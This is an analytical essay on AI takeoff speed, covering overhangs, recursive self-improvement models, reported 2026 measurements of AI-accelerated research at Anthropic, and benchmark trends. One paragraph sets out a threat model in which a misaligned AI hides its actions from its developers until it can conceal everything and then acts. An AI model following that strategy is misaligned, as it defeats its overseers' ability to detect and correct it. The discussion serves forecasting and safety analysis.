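Developers have improved language models largely through more computation, more data and many small gains in efficiency, and the systems sold at each stage have been useful. Christiano expects general AI to arrive in the same way. People who still expect a single large step therefore tend to think it will come from whatever replaces language models. They argue that once the new kind of system does anything impressive, it will need very little further research to reach superintelligence. Others think developers will add whatever language models lack to an existing model, in which case its current abilities would be steps towards the final system.

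Shah and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a replacement for the current approach to AI will arrive soon. Developers have built their data centres and trained their staff for the current approach, investors prefer it while it keeps delivering, and no rival shows comparable promise. They concede that these reasons are not decisive, because science has had many paradigm shifts and the rising cost of the current approach gives people a reason to look for a cheaper one. They do not discuss how a lack of investment in alternatives affects surprise. If hardly anyone funds alternatives, one is less likely to succeed in a given year, but its success would be more surprising because fewer people would be watching.

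### Thresholds

A system that must do several things well may be nearly useless until its weakest ability is good enough, and by then its other abilities may be far beyond human level. A self-driving car, for instance, might be much better than people at noticing bicycles years before it was safe enough to go on sale. When such cars appeared on the roads, cyclists' safety would improve abruptly even though the technology had improved gradually. Bostrom made a similar argument about an AI system with two subsystems, one of which contributes nothing until it passes a threshold.

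According to AI Impacts, if this argument were right, large jumps should happen whenever one process replaces another, but replacements are common and large jumps are not. People can also use a machine's strengths before it can do the whole job. Drivers already navigate by computer, so self-driving cars will not bring a sudden improvement in navigation. But this does not work for every strength. A computer's quick reactions are of little use while a human is steering.

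A small improvement in AI can also have a large effect if it crosses a threshold in the world rather than in the AI itself. A slightly better AI may be the first that can overpower an army, just as a slightly better boat may be the first that can reach the next island. AI Impacts replies with a hypothetical market in which current guns fire at 100 metres a second, and a gun firing at just over 500 would be a hundred times as useful as one firing at just under 500. Manufacturers would then be willing to develop the faster gun even if it cost almost a hundred times as much to make, so the speed of guns might jump without a jump in their value for money.

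That reply only works if the manufacturers know where the threshold is. It also concerns value for money, and a government at war may care more about having a weapon than about its price. Yudkowsky also objected that regulation keeps many improvements from earning anything. In 2021 researchers could already design a vaccine in a day but then needed years to get permission to sell it, so designing one in an hour would be worth little. If early AI systems cannot earn much, investors have no reason to develop them up to the threshold. Christiano thought there was plenty of room for profit in factories, solar panels, robots and data centres, and he doubted that every country would block them.

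Yudkowsky also described a threshold whose effects no market would make gradual. An AI system with aims its developers would reject would have good reason to wait while it could hide only 95% of what it was doing from them, and to act once it could hide everything. Its abilities might improve only slightly between these two points, but its behaviour would change completely, and the developers would have seen nothing alarming beforehand.

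The argument from uneven skills fits today's systems better than it fitted those of 2014. As Yudkowsky observed, early humans could not write computer code or do exact arithmetic at high speed when they first began to think in general terms. An AI system that gained the same generality tomorrow would already have those skills. How suddenly AI becomes more valuable therefore depends largely on whether people can supply the abilities that language models still lack. If they can, as an editor supplies judgement to a fast but careless writer, most of the value will arrive before the last weakness is fixed. If people cannot supply a missing ability, such as working reliably for weeks without supervision at machine speed, more of the value could arrive at once.

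### Unused computers and data

A new method might arrive when the world already has far more computing power than the method needs. Whoever found it could then immediately run a much larger version. Bostrom called this a hardware overhang. He also described a similar content overhang, in which an AI system learns to read well and quickly absorbs everything people have written.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that researchers with a promising system would be unlikely to spend years testing it on primitive hardware and scale it up only when it was nearly finished. Some programs are also hard to divide among many processors, and reading quickly would not help an AI with the main difficulty of designing a better system. AI Impacts similarly argues that a sudden opportunity to use more hardware needs a sudden cause, and the obvious candidate is the missing insight. A hardware overhang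 therefore makes a jump larger but does not explain why one would happen.

The size of the jump from a new idea depends on whether insight and computing power can replace each other. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* suggests that they once could, since researchers who wrote expert knowledge into their programs needed less computation. Steady growth in computing power would then have kept progress going between ideas. Recent ideas mostly help researchers use more computation, so the same idea could bring a bigger jump if it came later, when computers are more powerful. Shah and colleagues report an example from computer vision. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, overtook the established design only when researchers trained them on far more than the roughly one million images in the standard collection.

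The content overhang argument assumed that an AI would become intelligent before it read large amounts of human writing. Language models instead acquired their abilities by training on enormous quantities of text, which has removed much of that overhang. The hardware overhang has also shrunk for the leading developers, because they already devote huge amounts of computation to their largest models. But a much more efficient method could still use the data centres built for less efficient ones, so the success of language models has increased the hardware available to such a method.

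Christiano thinks developers will soon take profitable opportunities to build more capable AI. He argues that if someone can raise a sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have profitably raised half as much to train an AI that could only transform the world. Yudkowsky replied that this assumes the earlier system would be profitable, controllable and not far less capable than the later one, which are the points in dispute. Christiano did allow for a large overhang in one case, where people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or could not, for reasons unrelated to its capabilities. If they then suddenly became willing, he thought a sudden takeoff very likely. A rule that restricted the use of AI but not its development could therefore create the kind of jump he otherwise thinks improbable.

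### Copies

Training an AI system takes much more computation than running it. Once developers have trained a system, they can use the same computers to run many copies of it, so the number of capable AI workers might go from none to millions in a short time.

AI Impacts thinks this argument confuses the rapid spread of a product with a jump in quality. Almost every product takes a lot of effort to develop and much less to reproduce, and software is especially easy to copy. A new audio player can be on millions of machines within days, but it replaces one that was slightly worse, so the quality of audio players does not jump. If somebody produced human-level AI while all other AI was primitive, it would spread quickly and change a great deal, but the jump would have happened when that system was built, and copying would amplify it.

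Language models support this reply. Each new one can serve millions of users soon after release, but it usually replaces a predecessor that already did. Copying still matters for dominance because it lets a developer with a better system turn it into a large workforce sooner. A developer that kept its best system to itself could gain that workforce before outsiders knew the system existed.

### Probabilities and bets

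The two sides disagree less than the tone of their debate suggests. In online comments on the dispute, Christiano gave about a 30% chance that world output would double in one year before it had doubled over four years. He gave 10 to 20% to the more extreme scenario that Yudkowsky describes. Both figures are high for the best-known critic of the sudden-takeoff view, and much higher than the historical frequency of large jumps would suggest. Christiano had intended his doubling test to describe a change faster than any in history, but another participant pointed to estimates of past world output that show two comparable accelerations around the time of the agricultural revolution. Christiano doubted the estimates but accepted the point.

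Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find something to bet on because their predictions mostly agree until shortly before the end. Yudkowsky expected progress to continue as usual until then, and Christiano complained that Yudkowsky could not claim credit for events his view did not predict. They eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. He offered Yudkowsky one bit of credit if AI won gold, which is the evidence provided by an event that one view considers twice as likely as the other does.

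In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems, working under exam conditions without tools or internet access. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher who said that the method was not a narrow, task-specific one. The result counts against Christiano's forecast, but it is better evidence about the pace of progress than about jumps, because AI can reach a milestone early when progress is faster than expected, without any break in the trend. Christiano had written in advance that a win for Yudkowsky might raise his own estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

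The disagreement that matters most for surprise is about how companies and governments will act before a takeoff. Christiano expects those years to be hard to miss, with companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research and investment eventually reaching trillions. Yudkowsky said that, under his model, trillions in revenue and investment before the end were almost impossible. He also doubted that obvious warnings would change what governments do. He noted that during the Covid pandemic, regulators continued to work slowly, and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. If he is right about governments, they might not use the time that slow, visible progress would give them to prepare.

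## Whether AI that improves AI would produce a sudden acceleration

Good's argument is that if AI systems can do AI research, each improvement to them also improves the workforce that makes the next one. This doesn't depend on a missing insight or a stock of unused computers. Whether progress then speeds up slightly, speeds up for a while or keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the remaining discoveries get harder and on what research needs besides researchers.

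### The feedback loop

The usual name for this process is recursive self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) mostly avoids the term because writers define it in such different ways. The paper describes a loop that runs through algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computation to train a model of a given ability. By one measure, the computation needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

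1. Researchers find a better algorithm, which gives them a more capable model for the same amount of computation.
2. The developer puts the new model to work on AI research, where it writes code, runs experiments and suggests changes.
3. This adds to the efforts of the human staff, so the next improvement comes sooner.
4. The next model is more capable again. If it is also cheaper to run, the same computers can run more copies of it.

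Most technologies contribute to their own improvement to some degree without setting off explosive progress. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found that steady progress takes more and more research because good ideas become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues argue that fully automating research is not enough to cause an intelligence explosion if new ideas become scarce quickly or some other input runs short. They disagree with Good, who thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. They use the term *self-sustaining acceleration* for progress that keeps getting faster even when the developer adds no staff or chips.

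### When growth runs away

Shah and colleagues use a model of this process that they take from Ege Erdil and others. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and N the research input, roughly the number of researchers. With k as a constant,

growth rate of A = k × N^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and λ is lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as the software improves, so A^β corresponds roughly to Bostrom's recalcitrance.

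While people do the research, N grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, N is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1, every improvement raises the growth rate, so A grows faster than exponentially and, in the model, becomes infinite in a finite time. If r is less than 1, A keeps growing, but its growth rate falls.

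Even when r is above 1, the acceleration may be too slow to surprise anyone for years. Suppose that AI takes over all the research when software efficiency is on course to double in six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, which gives these stylised results:

| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold improvement | Time until A becomes infinite |
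|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 107% | 7.0 years | never |
| 0 | 100% | 5.0 years | never |
| 0.1 | 93% | 3.7 years | 7.5 years |
| 0.5 | 71% | 20 months | 20.5 months |

With a difference of 0.1, a doubling still takes three months after the software has improved a thousandfold, and rivals have had almost four years to notice. With a difference of 0.5, all the doublings after the thousandfold improvement together take less than three weeks in the model. Real software can't improve infinitely, but progress could be extremely fast before it reached its limits.

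The speed depends on the exponents λ and β, not only on their ratio, r. An r of 1.25 could come from a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.4, which puts the infinite point 7.5 years away, or from a λ of 1 and a β of 0.8, which puts it less than four years away.

The starting speed matters just as much. If automation added so many AI researchers that the first doubling took one month instead of six, all the times in the table would be one-sixth as long. Software would then improve a thousandfold in about 14 months even with λ − β at −0.1, where r is below 1 and growth is slowing. Davidson and Houlden, who modelled such an explosion for the research organisation Forethought, therefore treat the initial speed-up, the value of r and the distance to the limits of software as separate parameters. How abruptly automation happens also matters, because the initial speed-up arrives over years if AI takes over research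 one task at a time.

### Estimates of r

Shah and colleagues report estimates of r for several kinds of software. The estimate for computer chess is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so it is only slightly more than one standard error below 1. The others are above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. None of these estimates is precise enough to establish whether r is above or below 1. The estimates also come from research by humans whose computers were improving while they worked, and r might be lower for AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips.

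Eth and Davidson (2025) are more confident. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, they argue that evidence on how research effort improves AI algorithms suggests the loop could overcome diminishing returns, though the estimates don't support a much stronger claim.

For language models, the answer depends on numbers that developers rarely publish. When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of how fast the efficiency of the whole model-building process has grown, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. They also cite estimates that the staff of leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold. If research effort has roughly tripled each year, r is about 1.1 on the lower efficiency estimate and 2.1 on the higher one. With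 λ equal to 1, these values correspond roughly to the last two rows of the table, so switching from the lower estimate to the higher one changes the result from about seven years to about twenty months.

These calculations assume that AI already does all the research. AI now does only part of it, so Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by how much research effort rises when models become more capable, and by how much more capable models become when algorithms improve. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

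They estimate that this requires research productivity to rise by at least 15% for each one-unit rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests of AI. A smaller rise would not offset the greater difficulty of gaining the next unit. Judging by engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, productivity has risen by about 9% per unit since companies introduced coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on their own. Over ten units, productivity would grow 2.4-fold at 9% per unit and fourfold at 15%.

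Their paper, dated 15 September 2026, concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be strengthening. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and do not rule out that the loops could become strong enough soon.

### What might hold the loop back

The simple model assumes that research needs only researchers, but AI research also requires computers for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10%. If chips are scarce, a million extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

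How serious this is depends on how far thinking can replace experiments, for example by choosing them better. Suppose research effort equals the geometric mean of labour and experimental computing power. A millionfold increase in labour on the same chips then raises research effort a thousandfold. If research effort instead equals the harmonic mean, which stays close to the scarcer input, the same increase in labour less than doubles it. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies substitute between labour and computing power, using changes in the relative prices of the two. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

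Eth and Davidson think there may be ways around both this objection and another, that training a new system from scratch takes months. Better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips could run more of them as software improved. But some improvements appear only at large scale, as with transformers in computer vision. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the efficiency of the initial training on text has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. If so, AI researchers who saved computation by experimenting on small models would miss some of the gains.

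Another possible bottleneck is work that AI cannot yet do, such as deciding which problems are worth pursuing. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only ten times as fast, however capable the AI became. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, thinks this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful mathematical questions, but replies that they have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems without that ability. AI companies mainly want methods that work, and Patel thinks they can find many by persistently combining known ideas.

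The comparison with mathematics is weaker because results in AI research can be harder to check. A computer can easily check a formal proof, but a developer may need an expensive training run to find out whether a new model design works. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

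Uneven help of this kind would produce what they call growth spurts. Suppose that two necessary processes each use half of the computation. If AI cut the computation needed for one of them to almost nothing, overall efficiency would nearly double, and progress would then stall until AI could improve the other. Some components also have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can improve by at most a factor of two.

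A temporary acceleration could still affect which actor ends up ahead, even if it fell short of an intelligence explosion, because the leads in Bostrom's historical cases were short. The acceleration might also be confined to tasks whose answers are easy to check. A company's models could then become much better at optimising software without a comparable change in the wider economy.

Over a longer period, better AI also brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. This relieves some of the bottlenecks, but Cunningham and colleagues expect these larger economic loops to be slower.

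### Evidence from 2026

Two weeks after that paper, a larger group published a more urgent one, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They argue that automation could add the equivalent of millions of people to the mere thousands who work on the most advanced AI. They say preliminary evidence suggests the loop could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate, and so compress years of progress into months or less. The two papers are compatible, because Cunningham and colleagues describe the strength of the loop in 2026, while the GovAI paper describes what full automation could do.

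AI companies have begun to measure how much of their research AI does. By Anthropic's own count, its model Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and more than 26% in August. According to OpenAI figures that Patel also cites, the tenth of the company's researchers who use AI most were using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer and over $7,000 worth by the end of August.

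These figures measure how much companies use AI in research, not how fast the research goes. Even if the 26% of work that Claude led had previously taken 26% of the time and now took none, the remaining work would still take 74% of the original time, for a speed-up of about 1.35 times. Any larger speed-up would have to come from AI helping people with the work they still led.

Anthropic has also set itself a threshold for the pace of progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company must observe or expect its AI to be improving twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

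The company then gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, 11 weeks to examine the claim. METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, data on computing and staffing, and surveys of employees, and interviewed about 15 people. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its staff would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Their main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which the company's models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

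METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the other obvious explanations, such as a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough, might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

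The headline figure for the acceleration is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate of AI's share.

The staff's own estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people using Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such self-ratings may be unreliable. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and cited research showing that people struggle to judge their own speed-up accurately.

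If the twelvefold figure were right, extra labour alone would achieve little. In the simple model, a twelvefold rise in research labour that only doubles the pace implies a λ of about 0.28, far below the value of 1 assumed in some of the calculations above. The comparison is rough, because the newest model had been in use for only part of the year.

METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

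Five days after METR published its report, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on what the company expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The same month, OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model with a "High" capability for AI self-improvement, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

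AI-driven acceleration would sustain itself only if each more capable model raised the pace of progress again without help from extra staff or chips. A single doubling of the pace is not enough, because a very useful research tool could double it and leave it there. METR found that most of the effect came from AI assisting people rather than working alone. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One year of faster progress, measured mostly on tasks with clear answers, is too little evidence to tell whether it will compound. By AI Impacts' method, two years of progress in one year counts as a jump of only one year.

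### Whether outsiders would see it begin

METR's report surprised people who follow AI research closely. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. In late September, Ramez Naam had published a sceptical essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

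The sceptics had a reasonable case, because most of the evidence was inside the company. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could see one step up with its Mythos model and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration became clear only when METR added the unreleased models, three of which had finished training between July and October. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly wrote that it is hard for outside observers and policymakers to know how fast research is going, because most of it happens inside the leading companies. He defended the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers go faster.

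The public can see some signs, including new models, spending on data centres and what companies choose to disclose about automated research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, by early December OpenAI had also published figures on how well its successive base models predict text, and suggested using them to measure progress. But outsiders usually cannot check what a company says about its internal work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that when Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, only the company's own documents showed the original date or the new one.

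A company may also disclose less than it suspects. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August report with the private version that METR read. The private version put the central estimate just below a factor of 2, but added that it seemed plausible the company exceeded 2 overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, almost four months after that date, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

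In the slower of the two accelerating cases in the table, outsiders who learned of progress four months late would be less than one doubling behind at the start. In the faster case, the software would have improved only about 26-fold four months before the curve ended, so outsiders with the same delay would know only of that 26-fold improvement when it ended.

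## How abrupt AI progress has been, and how well it was forecast

Outsiders learn late what happens inside AI companies, but they have years of test scores for the models those companies release. They can use these scores to see where progress has been abrupt, and compare them with earlier forecasts to see who was surprised.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

By 2022 developers could predict fairly well how much better a larger language model would be at predicting text, but much less well what else it would be able to do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Performance stays close to random guessing up to a certain scale and then rises well above that level. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025)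 repeats a well-known example in which a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) scored 1% on a benchmark, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

If general abilities arrived this suddenly, even a developer could not know what its next model would do. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the suddenness came mostly from the scoring. Shah and colleagues report that most of the apparent jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, were on tasks that used multiple-choice questions or gave credit only for an exact match. Under exact matching, an answer with one wrong digit gets no more credit than one that is entirely wrong.

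If an answer has n parts and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability pⁿ. Suppose that the answers in the example had five parts. The scores would then imply the following:

| Parameters | Whole answers right | Each part right |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 40% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 60% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 96% |

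The gaps in size between the models are also uneven. The second is about twice as large as the first, and the third is more than 13 times as large as the second. For each doubling in size, accuracy on a single part rose by about 18 percentage points between the first two models and by about 9 between the last two. On this measure there was no leap, and progress was slowing. The choice of five parts is arbitrary, but any number from three upwards gives the same pattern.

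*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same contrast in real results. Accuracy jumps, while cross-entropy loss, which reflects how much probability the model gives to the correct text, falls smoothly.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found another way a total score can hide gradual change. They sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell, and then improved steadily. At first the two patterns cancelled out, so the total stayed flat. It began to rise sharply when performance on the easy questions turned upwards again. Wu and Lo used the separate curves to predict where the sharp rise would begin and how well larger models would perform.

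The early graphs also had few points, and five models spread over a huge range of sizes can make a smooth curve look like a sudden jump. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) therefore combined results from many families of models. According to Shah and colleagues, Ruan's team found that three underlying factors explained most of the variation in scores on eight standard benchmarks. The main factor, something like general competence, rose smoothly as training computation grew 100,000-fold. The same method accurately predicted abilities that Wei and colleagues had classed as emergent.

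Shah and colleagues accept these results but do not think they settle the matter. People usually care about the all-or-nothing measure. A program that is 95% correct may not run, and a plan with one fatal mistake fails. Nobody has shown how to predict the all-or-nothing score reliably from the smooth one. Researchers may also have chosen the smooth measures only after seeing a jump on the natural measure, in which case the smooth measures would not have helped anyone predict the jump.

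Their own case for continuity relies more on the size of the jumps. On most tasks where researchers have reported emergence, the jump was no more than 50 percentage points. Shah and colleagues searched the literature for models that went from chance to more than 90% accuracy in one step and found only a few. GPT-3 made such a jump on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 on a task that its designers had chosen because larger models tended to do worse on it. Each time, training computation had risen about tenfold or more. At the usual fourfold annual growth, a tenfold rise takes about 20 months, so each step passed over the intermediate scales at which a developer might have noticed the ability forming.

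Broad averages are easier to predict than single tasks, but how much easier depends on who is predicting. Shah and colleagues cite a study by David Owen in which extrapolating average scores over a tenfold increase in computation gave errors of up to 20 points, which could be the difference between a model that fails half the time and one that mostly succeeds. Another study predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within one point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computation. The second kind of forecast requires training a series of small models by the same method as the large one, which the developer can do but a rival or a government without the method cannot.

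These studies also kept the software around the model fixed. Shah and colleagues warn that someone outside the company might discover a much better way to use a model it already sells. All the model's users would then gain abilities that nobody had tested for safety, with no new release to draw attention to the change.

### A steady index and a leap on one test

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the closest thing to a long record of AI's general ability. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates the rise at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, but warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

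The rate of progress therefore roughly doubled within a short period, but the scores themselves jumped much less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in June 2024, scored 130.0, and OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December. At the earlier rate of 8 points a year, that increase would have taken 19 months instead of six, so o1 came about 13 months early. AI Impacts counts a jump as even moderate only if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

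A smaller jump could fall within the margin of error. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's leading model in June 2026, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to about five and a half months of progress. Scores also change when Epoch revises its method, as it did in Barry (2026), *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. A small difference between two editions may therefore reflect the revision rather than a change in capability.

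An index of the best model can also stay smooth while the companies' ranking changes. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts by a pseudonymous writer, separates the scores by company. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, and for a while it alone set the pace. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled and they caught up, so the industry as a whole sped up only once.

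This pattern suggests another explanation for the acceleration that METR attributed mostly to AI's help with research. Anthropic may have got the benefit of reasoning models a year after OpenAI did. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also conceded that growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. However, METR had internal evidence that nostalgebraist lacked. Whatever the cause, Anthropic moved from behind to the front while the industry's trend stayed almost straight.

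GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, was a jump on some tests and an ordinary advance on others. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard testing software.

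Astra's general score was unremarkable by comparison. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives it 166 on Epoch's index, two points above Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-5 had scored 150 thirteen months earlier, so the best score rose about 15 points a year, close to the existing trend. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

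Artificial Analysis (2026) also found uneven gains. Astra made a large jump on a test of factual knowledge, mainly because its hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%. Its accuracy improved only modestly. On a test of long office tasks, it beat OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by about 90 Elo points. By the usual formula, Astra would win about 63% of direct comparisons, which is a clear but moderate improvement.

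The ARC Prize Foundation also tested Astra with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, the material it can consider at once. Astra then scored 99.9%. OpenAI says one such feature, in its coding tool, lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier work when it runs out of room, instead of repeatedly compressing everything into a summary. The same model gained 37 points on the same day from a change in the software around it. This makes Shah and colleagues' warning about better ways to use existing models a practical concern. A forecaster who tracked only new models would have missed a gain larger than most emergent jumps.

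Hacking is the most important exception to the smooth general trend, because an attacker can use it directly against a rival. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded the institute's trends for cyber tasks. GPT-5.5 was almost exactly on trend on Epoch's general index, where it scored 158.7 in April. A straight line rising 14 points a year from o1-mini's score in September 2024 gives 159. OpenAI later called Astra "a significant jump in cyber capabilities" and placed it in the "Critical" category, the highest for cyber capabilities in its safety rules. Someone who watched only the general index would have had no warning of either change.

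### Longer tasks

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, using a method described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt them and records how long the successful attempts take. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to how long the task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which, according to the curve, the system has a 50% chance of success.

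The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the system works on them. It is an average over very uneven abilities. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it completed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its estimates using more tasks. Most stayed within their earlier margins of error, but the growth rate changed. The online essay *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizable share of their computation for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

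METR's tasks then became too easy for the best models. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. For the next six months, the best-known chart of AI progress could not have shown a jump beyond that length. On 20 November METR published new results based on a wider range of tests, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is still about tenfold a year, so the predicted slowdown had not yet arrived.

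This exponential growth and the straight line on Epoch's index appear to be the same trend in different units. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a doubling of METR's 80% horizon has coincided with a rise of about five points on the index. At 14 points a year, that rise takes a little over four months. By either measure, progress since late 2024 has been very fast but not abrupt.

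METR's newer tests show where these trends may not apply. As Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, METR asked models to design new AI tests for its researchers, who found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Training is harder when success is difficult to define or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

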